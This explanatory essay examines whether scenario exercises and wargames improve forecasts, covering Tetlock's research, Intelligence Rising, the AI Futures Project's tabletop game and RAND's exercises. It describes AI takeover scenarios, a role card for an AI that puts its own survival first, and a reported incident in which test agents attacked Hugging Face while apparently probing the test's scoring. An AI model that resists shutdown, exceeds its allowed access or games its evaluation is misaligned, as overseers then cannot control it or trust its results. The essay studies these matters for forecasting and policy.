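Tetlock calls experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". Cato Unbound describes foxes as comfortable with complexity and often saying "maybe". Foxes were better forecasters in most of Tetlock's research, but the scenario exercises affected them more than they affected hedgehogs, who tended to dismiss the odd scenarios. Foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected.

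When Tetlock confronted experts with their illogical totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise. This complicates recruiting for wargames, because a vivid game may most distort the forecasts of open-minded specialists, who otherwise seem like ideal players.

The total of 158% would have been wrong whatever happened in Canada. The loss of accuracy is less certain to recur, because it depends on how a few cases turned out. An exercise that makes people expect more change will seem to hurt their forecasts in a stable period but might seem to help in a turbulent one. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, and a different result might have improved some of the imaginative experts' scores.

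#### When imagining alternatives helps

Thinking about several outcomes removed the bias in Hirt and Markman's experiment but inflated the probabilities in Tetlock's, possibly because people gave their answers in different ways. Hirt and Markman's students chose one point on a scale, so moving towards one relationship meant moving away from its opposite. Tetlock's experts could raise the probability of each outcome without lowering the others.

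If this explanation is right, organisers can make scenario work safer by requiring each player's probabilities to add up to 100%. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project that Tetlock helped lead, taught volunteers this rule. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, its annual training took less than an hour and covered either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario version had forecasters question their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities added up. Collins considers the training a rare success in teaching people to overcome their biases. The forecasters learned several things at once, however, so this success doesn't show that the 100% rule was responsible.

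### Experiments on scenario planning

Business researchers have found some benefits in scenario planning, in which people compare several written futures. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that it could widen ranges that people had made too narrow. Suppose Arden's managers give ranges for ten quantities, such as orders and repair costs, and say they are 90% sure of each. If only five ranges contain the true figure, the managers are overconfident. Wider ranges that contained nine of the ten true figures would be better forecasts, even if the managers had widened them only because unlikely futures had come to seem more likely.

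A vivid scenario could make forecasts less useful by widening ranges that were already wide enough. A manager who predicts between zero and a million orders will almost certainly be right, but that range is too wide to help plan a factory.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found that scenario planning reduced framing effects, which occur when people respond differently to the same facts because of the wording. For instance, a manager might approve a launch described as having an 80% chance of success but reject the same launch described as having a 20% chance of failure. Reducing this effect makes decisions more consistent, but it doesn't make the 80% estimate more accurate.

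In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that experts viewed a long-range investment more favourably after seeing a scenario in which it did well. That would be sensible if the scenario contained new facts, but not if it was one invented future among many. Whoever chooses the scenario can therefore influence the players' later forecasts, perhaps without meaning to. An organiser could measure this influence by giving different scenarios to randomly chosen groups.

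This body of evidence is small. Litchfield and Fan wrote in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (2007) that rigorous studies of scenario planning were scarce. The experiments also measured different things, so Schoemaker's wider ranges don't contradict Tetlock's inflated totals. The same exercise could make a manager less overconfident about next year's orders and also too willing to believe that the regulator will ban the battery.

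### Better prepared, but not necessarily better at forecasting

An exercise can help people notice options, coordinate or respond faster without improving their forecasts. Litchfield and Fan studied how people approach a problem without a list of possible answers. Participants read about a burger chain manager who complained that her staff kept stealing food. Those who had to think of more than one explanation produced more detailed alternatives and were more willing to delay acting to look for information.

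But Litchfield and Fan also found signs that having several good explanations could make people feel they didn't need more data. Similarly, a company that has played out three responses to a rival may look into all of them, or it may decide it has already covered everything.

Most evidence for gains in coordination and speed comes from participants' own reports. The 14 managers whom Azarcon and Grefalde interviewed credited war games with revealing blind spots, and participants in exercises about advanced AI also report that playing changed their thinking. These reports are useful because participants can often tell whether they met a colleague they will need in an emergency or discovered that two departments had incompatible plans. They are less able to tell whether they would now respond faster.

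An organiser could test this by randomly choosing half of a company's teams to play, then giving every team an unannounced problem a few months later. Observers who didn't know which teams had played could time the decisions and count the workable options each team considered. The problem should differ from the one in the game, or the players might repeat an answer they remembered.

Preparing for an unlikely event can make sense, so a game that inflates the players' estimate of its probability doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose a recall plan would cost Arden $20,000 and save it $1 million if a battery caught fire. The plan is worth buying if the chance of a fire is above 2%. If the true chance is 3% and the managers come out of a dramatic game believing it is 30%, they will still make the right decision. But if the true chance is 0.5% and the game raises their estimate to 5%,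 they will waste the money.

### Recording forecasts before and after play

Organisers can check how a game affects players' forecasts by asking for probabilities before and after it, then scoring the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Players should give their first forecasts before they read the scenario, because reading it may change their minds. Asking again after they read it, and once more after play, would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the game. Players should write their final forecasts privately, before the group discusses the game, so that one confident colleague doesn't sway everyone.

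Suppose the sales manager's forecasts for the battery market change as follows:

| Outcome this year | Before reading the scenario | After play |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms sell | 30% | 10% |
| One firm sells alone | 20% | 5% |
| Both wait for the standard | 40% | 80% |
| The regulator forbids the product | 10% | 5% |

The Brier score can handle more than two outcomes. The Good Judgment Project's version, which *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes, adds up the squared differences for all the outcomes, so scores run from 0 to 2 (lower is better). If both firms wait, the manager's score before the exercise is

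0.3² + 0.2² + (0.4 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.50

and her score after play is about 0.06. If one firm sells alone instead, her score gets worse, from 0.90 to about 1.56. Play made her more confident, which pays off only if she is right.

One question can't show whether playing generally improves forecasts. Six players' forecasts of the same event aren't six independent tests, because the players all saw the same game and the same outcome will settle every forecast. A company needs far fewer questions than the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, but it would have to ask dozens, preferably across several exercises. It should also ask the same questions of similar people who spend the day discussing the written scenario without playing, because thinking about the subject for a day might itself improve forecasts.

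Some questions should be about the scenario's assumptions. Arden's players could estimate the chance that both batteries pass by March and, separately, the chance that both firms wait if the batteries pass. If the batteries fail, only the first forecast can be scored. If the players' average estimate of the chance of passing rises from 30% to 50% during the day, Arden's managers should be suspicious, because nobody tested a battery that day.

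## Exercises about advanced AI: how they are built and what they report

The people who organise exercises about advanced AI give the lack of precedents as a main reason for running them. Arden's managers could look up how earlier batteries sold, but there is no record of how governments behave when AI becomes better than people at building more AI, because this has never happened.

In the best-documented exercises, players usually raced one another to build powerful AI, and agreements to slow down came late or fell apart. But the organisers had decided how fast AI could improve, and a dice roll often determined whether it was safe. No organiser appears to have published players' pre-game forecasts and compared them with later events.

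### Why organisers use games

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) at RAND, an American research organisation. AGI is still hypothetical and people disagree about what would count, but one common definition is AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than through rules made in advance. They argue that games help with this kind of problem because nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect one another.

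Organisers also want to see how the parties respond to one another, which is hard to work out alone. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that many players become humbler about planning after other teams' goals get in the way of their good intentions.

These are good reasons to use the exercises for exploring, but they don't make the results accurate. Unlike the British unit that re-enacted submarine attacks, these organisers have no recent events to check their rules against. An organiser who is wrong about how a government would respond to AGI may not find out for years.

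### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out a free-form role-play about AI strategy in 2017 and turned it into a structured game, Intelligence Rising, in 2019. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create the game, says in *Intelligence Rising* that the game usually lasts about four hours.

Players typically form four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team can take two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research among projects. The policy actions can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a blockade or a recruitment drive, but with only two per turn, teams have to leave most problems alone. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others', and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator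 then works out the results of all the moves at once.

New AI capabilities in the game come from a technology tree, a chart of which advances lead to which others. One lane covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Teams move up the levels by researching them. At the fourth level, research can produce either AGI, which in this game means a system that acts to pursue goals, or an equally transformative collection of AI services. The organisers call both "radically transformative AI" because they expect either to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players can affect who develops such AI first, but they can't discover errors in the chart by playing.

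The facilitator keeps scores for each team's budget and for its soft, hard and cyber power, and uses them to rule on the players' actions, often with dice. If the Chinese government tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, the outcome depends on both the government's cyber power and the roll. New AI products also cause problems such as disinformation, which lower a global stability score if nobody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

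When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll typically determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is 70% with one system, 0.7² = 49% with two and 0.7³ ≈ 34% with three. This rule may be sensible, but it builds the danger of a race with several winners into the game.

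#### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The evidence is mainly the recollections of the three facilitators, since they filled in a form after only 17 of the games. A colleague who hadn't run any of the games asked each facilitator to list lessons separately, and the three then grouped the lessons together. This kept them from copying one another's lists, but they acknowledge that they had been exchanging experiences for years.

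When research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They spent a lot of time convincing governments that safety mattered, then cut corners on safety near the end. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke it.

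In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the developers have become more concerned about this kind of military action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say running the games made them much more worried about war. They also wrote the rules, so some of the outcomes that alarmed them may reflect their own assumptions.

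In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever waited, although many players knew a lot about the risks. This is useful evidence because it is a decision the players made themselves. But they made it in the last minutes of a game with victory conditions, when a team that waited might lose to a rival and would never see the benefit. Players were sometimes more cautious earlier. According to the facilitators, pausing development before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though they suspect a pause is less realistic.

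The rules strongly influenced some of the other patterns. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also report that China can nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States can, but facilitators made American teams that tried it pass an extra check, representing opposition from Congress or a legal challenge.

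The players had more influence on how national blocs formed. The organisers presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players spent most turns planning together at the same table without being told to. The players were mostly from Europe and the United States, so they may have been acting out a Western idea of China. They also portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States.

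Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unsure whether confident portrayals are accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an election in the game.

#### A fast timetable that looked better with time

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to leave thinking that change might come sooner than they had assumed, and a short timetable also kept the game's politics familiar. Looking back in 2024, the designers thought the fast timetable had been surprisingly accurate. However, nobody seems to have scored it, and any credit for its accuracy belongs to the designers, since the players had no part in setting it.

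The game was less accurate about who would lead. It focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but start-ups built many of the most innovative systems. The designers expected AI products to become hugely popular but didn't specifically anticipate ChatGPT.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that their three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about the results, and that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The researchers would like other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the lessons. The patterns of late agreements and attacks on the leader would be easier to believe if they also appeared in a game with a different chart and different facilitators.

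### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027. It says in *About Us* that it has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Each game takes four hours and has eight to 14 players. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staffers and journalists.

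The exercise starts in April 2027 in the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that writes software better than the best people do, and China has stolen it and is running a copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards. The players therefore take as given the organisers' forecasts about the technology, the theft and the governments' earlier inaction.

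In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game he took part in with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace set out in AI 2027.

Most of these games end with superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. Players can try to prevent this ending, but the timetable leads to it, so it is close to an assumption. The players' decisions along the way are more informative. According to the AI Futures Project, every game has included cyberattacks, some an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

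#### From the exercises to AI 2027 and back

The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen of these exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed its forecast *AI 2027*. It also credits trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and the forecasters' earlier forecasting successes.

The scenario's dates seem to have come mainly from these other sources. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, points to separate forecasts about computing power, timelines and the speed of the final stage. For that last stage, the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said they would be somewhat faster, and the team reasoned that these gains would compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year. Researchers can check the dates against events without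 knowing anything about the games.

It is hard to tell which parts of the AI 2027 scenario came from the exercises, though the decisions of governments and companies are the most likely. New games now start from the scenario's version of April 2027. If one of them ends much as the scenario does, that adds little support for the scenario, because both rest on the same assumptions.

#### A person playing the AI

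Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, and got a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other games have used a range of possible goals, including good, bad and mixed ones.

The organisers decide what the dice can produce. If they give the AI dangerous goals on four of a die's six faces, it will have them in about 20 out of 30 games, whatever the human players do. That count reflects the organisers' choice and is not evidence of how often real AI systems will have dangerous goals.

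A human player decides how the AI pursues its goals, and no person can plan as well as a superintelligence. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. This could make the AI seem too weak, but a facilitator could also make it too strong by ruling too readily that its plans succeed. After a game in which the AIs used persuasion to great effect, one player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

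One person may also have to act for a vast number of AI systems. In that game, the AI player ran systems with different instructions that often conflicted. The five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power and money, so it seemed reasonable to play a few groups and treat the rest as minor. That simplification would fail if power were spread among thousands of systems with different goals.

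In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology the teams develop, so nobody has to imitate a superintelligence. The drawback is that a safety roll has to represent all the goals and plans the AI might have.

#### When a different government is cautious

One participant played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected the real parties to act, and the AIs won easily.

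The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could try to win the race and accept some risk of a takeover. China was therefore willing to accept almost any pause that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its counterproposal. When China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't worried about a takeover.

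The organisers decided before play began that the governments would be cautious, so the exercise did not forecast that decision. This assumption may have determined the ending. The players worked out how much each government could achieve by being cautious.

But each version was played only once, and the AI's goals may have differed between the games. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought the Chinese side could have played more aggressively. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to try anything else. An earlier start or a more aggressive Chinese player might have changed the result.

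In the second game, missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of computing power, which suddenly made Taiwan, the largest source of new supply, more important. People can check this consequence without trusting the umpire. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three each month, a month's production equals 3% of the stock. If missiles destroy 80 units, the same production equals 15% of what remains. Anyone could have worked this out beforehand, but playing the game brought it up, as with the missing dry docks in the US Navy's games.

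#### Rulings made in a hurry

Another participant, who had played both the AI Futures Project's exercise and a shorter one, was frustrated by the rulings in both. The participant wanted accurate responses to the players' creative strategies, but the results were limited by how quickly the game master could improvise rulings. The shorter exercise took an hour and a half and the other more than six hours, but the participant thought the two were about equally informative.

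Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found it hard to rule on actions during the game. Players can try almost anything, so a facilitator may need to apply knowledge of AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers within a few minutes. Their facilitators differed in how they handled nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI, so two groups could make the same decisions and get different endings.

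Longer games or more umpires would allow more careful rulings, but nobody has experience of what a superintelligence can do. An organiser could at least have two umpires rule separately on the most important moves. If they often disagreed, players would know not to rely much on the ending.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Ten to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis, usually playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the four exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, a facilitator played the national security adviser. After a briefing, the participants discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and recommend what to do. They then receive a second briefing, in which the crisis has developed further and usually worsened.

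Those four exercises began in spring 2025 and used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, someone has used a cyberattack to take control of vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

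The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack:

| Suspected attacker | What participants thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| AI agents acting alone | Work with China quickly to lock down networks |

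The participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have entered. They wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted the government could do it. After the second briefing, they wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and how to communicate with it.

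From these discussions, Smith and colleagues identify several needs, including faster ways to trace an attack and analyse an AI model, more resilient infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. Participants considered who was responsible because the organisers had asked them to, but their discussion showed how much the response depended on the answer.

The organisers wrote both turns in advance, so a group's first recommendations couldn't stop the AI agents from spreading. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about whether any response would have worked. It also provides none about how likely such an attack is, because RAND chose the scenario to study a loss of control over AI.

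The four exercises are better evidence about gaps in preparation, since a former official may know whether her department had a plan for disconnecting a power station. However, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth exercise, which had no analysts. Comparing that exercise with the other three could show whether officials and analysts ask for different things, but Smith and colleagues mostly combine the results.

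#### Other scenarios

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, covers a scenario called Two Moonshots. China announces a $200 billion project to achieve AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have achieved it already and asks Washington for immediate support. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, writes that participants in the six runs wanted credible ways to verify technical claims and better arrangements for dealing with AI companies. The scenario makes the first request likely, because the company's claim is one of the two developments participants must respond to.

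A later scenario is about the misuse of AI to create new biological threats, including an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that used this scenario with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists.

Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Repeating the exercises suits that goal because it can show which needs keep coming up.

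### Exercises for governments and AI companies

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Canadian think tank CIGI co-hosted a longer exercise, a full day of work on scenarios about AI and national security. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the participants came from government, academia and business. CIGI calls the findings preliminary and offers them as a foundation for more detailed planning.

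AI companies appear to have published little about their own exercises, though their staff have played in exercises run by others. Four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games were for groups at AI companies. Those games could be especially useful for predicting companies' decisions, because some of the players may later help make those decisions. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report separately on what those four groups did, and employees may behave better in front of a visiting facilitator than they would in a real race.

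### Who plays, and what they predict beforehand

Many Intelligence Rising players were already interested in the risks of AI. Most games were for existing groups that had heard about Intelligence Rising by word of mouth. Another five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI or work on it. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They probably understood the technology better than most people, but they may also have shared assumptions about how an AI race would go.

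RAND chose its participants more deliberately, starting with people whose government offices dealt with AI policy and then adding people from other agencies that AGI might affect. Experts and earlier invitees recommended others. This approach brought in officials without technical backgrounds, who would also be involved in a real crisis.

Who should play depends on the exercise's purpose. Animal-welfare advocates adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise into a three-hour game about AI and animals, and chose participants who might influence their movement's direction. That choice makes sense if the aim is to change the movement's strategy, but to predict what meat companies will do, the organisers need players who think like meat executives.

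None of these organisers seems to have published forecasts that players made before a game. CSER surveys Intelligence Rising's players before and after they play, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave those results for a later publication. They report that playing made some people more willing to believe that AI could transform society, but say this is only the facilitators' impression. At RAND, notetakers record the issues that participants raise and the capabilities they want, but Smith and colleagues do not describe participants writing down probabilities.

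Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026. If the participants had estimated, before and after the exercise, the chance of a deadly cyberattack by AI agents in that period, RAND could have scored both sets of estimates by now.

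## Whether the findings carry over to exercises about advanced AI

Nobody has published scored forecasts from exercises about advanced AI, so the evidence for relying on them has to come from role-plays about other subjects. The best of it is Green's work on eight conflicts. That work probably applies to a dispute that an AI company and a government will settle within weeks, but it gives almost no support to a game that covers ten years and ends with AI more capable than people.

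Some events in 2025 and 2026 resembled what happened in the exercises, but they don't settle the question, because the organisers' claims had no dates and some were too general to be wrong.

### The conditions behind Green's results

In each of Green's eight conflicts, a few identifiable parties were already in dispute and had to make one decision soon. In the Water Dispute, for example, Iraqi and Syrian troops were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called the two governments together. Forecasters had to say whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb a Syrian dam, or Syria would release more water. Green listed only 31 options in total, or about four per conflict.

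| Condition | Green's conflicts | Exercises about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few identifiable parties | Yes | Four teams in Intelligence Rising, but one player in the AI Futures Project's game may represent everyone who works on AI safety |
| A dispute already under way | Yes | The organisers invent it |
| One decision, to be made soon | Yes | RAND's groups advise on one crisis, but the other games cover months or years of decisions |
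| A short list of options | Three to six | RAND's groups start from prepared options, but players in the other games can try almost anything |
| Human decision-makers | All of them | Most of them, until an AI starts to act for itself |

RAND's exercises come closest to meeting the conditions. But their participants usually all play American officials, so nobody negotiates for the other side.

An exercise that fails a condition may still be accurate. The conditions describe the conflicts that two researchers happened to study, and nobody has tested whether accuracy falls when the same role-play involves a distant decision instead of a near one. Only the condition that the list of options be short has some evidence behind it, since Green's role-players did worse when they had more options.

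Role-players did better than game theorists in every conflict Green studied, and these ranged from one employee's pay grade to a threatened war. The subject of AI therefore isn't in itself a reason to reject his results.

### Next month compared with the next ten years

In an invented example, a laboratory called Larkfield plans to release a new model in six weeks. A government institute has found that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, and it wants two more months of tests. The two sides will meet next month. Larkfield could release the model on schedule, sell it only to approved customers, or wait for the tests. The government could also go to court to stop the release.

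This dispute meets all five conditions. An organiser could describe it in two pages and have ten groups act out the meeting. The players wouldn't know the secret test results or what Larkfield's investors had told its managers, but that might not matter much. Green relied on published accounts for the Water Dispute, where 90% of the role-playing groups were right, and for the Telco Takeover, where only 40% were. For the Personal Grievance case, he interviewed the three main people involved, who also commented on his drafts, and 60% of groups were right.

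A ten-year path to AI more capable than people is a different kind of problem, in which the organiser doesn't even know who the parties will be. A game played in 2016 about the next ten years would have had no team for Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

Errors also build up over a long series of decisions. Suppose the path depends on ten decisions, and role-play predicts each one correctly 62% of the time, as in Green's studies. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

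0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.8%

The most common decision among several groups was right in seven of Green's eight conflicts. Even at that rate, the chance of ten correct forecasts in a row is about 26%. A forecaster may not need every step to be right, because different paths can lead to the same ending. But after the first wrong step, the players are acting out a dispute that the real parties may never have.

Between decisions, someone also has to say what AI can do by then and what the last decision led to. These assumptions affect what the players choose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's review of forecasting methods, reports that participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises gave dramatically different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An organiser who moves the arrival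 of AGI from 2035 to 2028 might therefore get different decisions from the same players.

### When a person plays the AI

The findings are hardest to apply to the role of the AI itself, because nobody has any experience of being a superintelligence. Students who played nurses or managers had never held those jobs, but they knew what it was like to want more money or to fear looking weak. If role-play works because players pick up the same biases as the real parties, this shared experience is essential.

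An organiser can leave the AI's motives to the player, who will probably supply human ones, such as pride, fear of death and a wish to do something interesting before the session ends. The organiser can instead write the motives on a card, as in the game where Steven Adler rolled dice and got an AI that put its own survival first, but then the player is acting out the designer's theory of the AI's motives.

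Human players may still be useful for representing AI systems, because those systems might have some human motives. AI 2027 describes how developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, which lets it imitate almost any author, and then train it to follow instructions, which gives it something like drives. The organiser would still have to guess which human motives the systems share.

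Guessing what an AI system will do is difficult even for systems that already exist. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. A player with Adler's card would have had no obvious reason to do that.

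Having a language model play the AI would replace the human player's motives with the tendencies of a present-day model. The system in the scenario is supposed to be far more capable, and its developers may have trained it differently.

A person playing an AI can still help to forecast what people will do. If that player follows a role card and offers a president a cure for cancer in return for more computing power, the other players have to decide whether to accept. Their answer is a conditional forecast of human behavior, which role-play has some record of getting right.

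### The nearest decisions are still human

A defender of the exercises could reply that people will make the next important decisions about AI. Executives decide when to release a model, and ministers decide whether to regulate it. Automation is most advanced in AI research, but Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that people still directed the strategy of the leading laboratories.

This is a good reply for decisions in the next few months. Executives and officials may ask an AI for advice, but an organiser can reproduce that by letting the players use the same tools. The reply is weaker for exercises set further in the future, because by then people may hand over more of their decisions to AI, or approve its recommendations without understanding them.

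It also supports running a role-play of Larkfield's meeting, which differs from the exercises organisers usually run. This would be less exciting than a game about superintelligence, but Green's results would apply to it.

### Comparing the exercises with events

The Intelligence Rising games ran from 2020 to 2024, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their findings in February 2025, so knowledge of later events couldn't have influenced the findings. However, the game's two stated purposes are to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and forecasting wasn't its main aim.

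To count as a successful forecast, a claim should have a date, be specific enough to be proved wrong, and go beyond what informed people already expected. The table applies these tests to three patterns from Intelligence Rising and one claim by a co-author of AI 2027.

| Claim | Dated | Specific | Less than obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies race one another | No | Partly | No |
| Agreements to slow down come late, and someone usually breaks them | No | Partly | Partly |
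| An unexpected crisis could change the course of AI | No | No | No |
| Hacking by AI will scare people before bioweapons do, and governments will come under pressure to act | No | Yes | Partly |

#### Racing and pausing

AI companies have raced. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. But the companies were already racing when the facilitators wrote up their games, so it wasn't difficult to predict that they would continue.

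No team in Intelligence Rising ever agreed to wait before deploying its most powerful AI, but two AI companies reported pauses in their work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that after internal safety tests OpenAI had also shelved a model due for release in October.

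These pauses don't contradict the games. The facilitators were asking about radically transformative AI, which nobody has built yet, and OpenAI began releasing another powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. But the forecast that "companies race" isn't very useful if it is compatible with both racing and pausing. A claim that no leading company would delay a model for safety reasons before 2027 would have been much more informative, and probably wrong.

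Gruetzemacher and colleagues also list as a recurring theme that unexpected crises could alter the path of AI. The Hugging Face attack fits this theme, but so would almost any accident that made a company change its plans. Even an accident that changed nothing would not contradict the theme, because it says only that crises could have an effect.

#### Agreements

In September 2026, governments and companies reached two agreements that resemble moves in the games. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a series of talks, the next due by November, Axios reported. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced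 in court.

Neither agreement requires anyone to slow down, so neither is the kind that usually collapsed in Intelligence Rising. Both are only days old, so it is too soon to know whether anyone will break them. No one can say whether they came late, because that depends on when transformative AI arrives. The talks weren't much of a surprise, since American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

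The incident channel also resembles the cooperation with China that some participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises recommended. But that was advice for an imaginary crisis, and RAND didn't report it as a prediction of what the two governments would do.

#### Hacking before bioweapons

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that he expected AI to scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism, and governments to come under intense pressure to step in.

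The public alarms of summer 2026 were indeed about hacking, and the White House accord followed within months. But AI companies had already taken precautions against biological weapons. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that by February 2026, OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High" and Anthropic had moved to a stricter level of protection. Whether Alexander was right therefore depends on whether he is judged by the public alarms or by the companies' earlier concerns.

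He also thought AI hacking would weaken the case for a pause, because the United States wouldn't want to fall behind China. Hacking by OpenAI's own agents led the company to pause for a few weeks, although he didn't mean a pause that short or by only one company.

Even if the whole claim had come true, it would be weak evidence for role-play, because people could have reached the same conclusion without playing a game. Alexander's reasons were that AI was improving quickly at coding, that hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

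### What the grade for AI 2027 measures

AI 2027 itself is easier to check because it contains dates and numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated each measure's pace relative to the scenario, so a measure that advanced half as far as predicted would score 50%. Overall, they concluded that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The AI Futures Project later revised this figure upwards.

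They also worked out what this pace would mean for the scenario's most dramatic year. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and has AI advancing from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

This calculation moves the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo got a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

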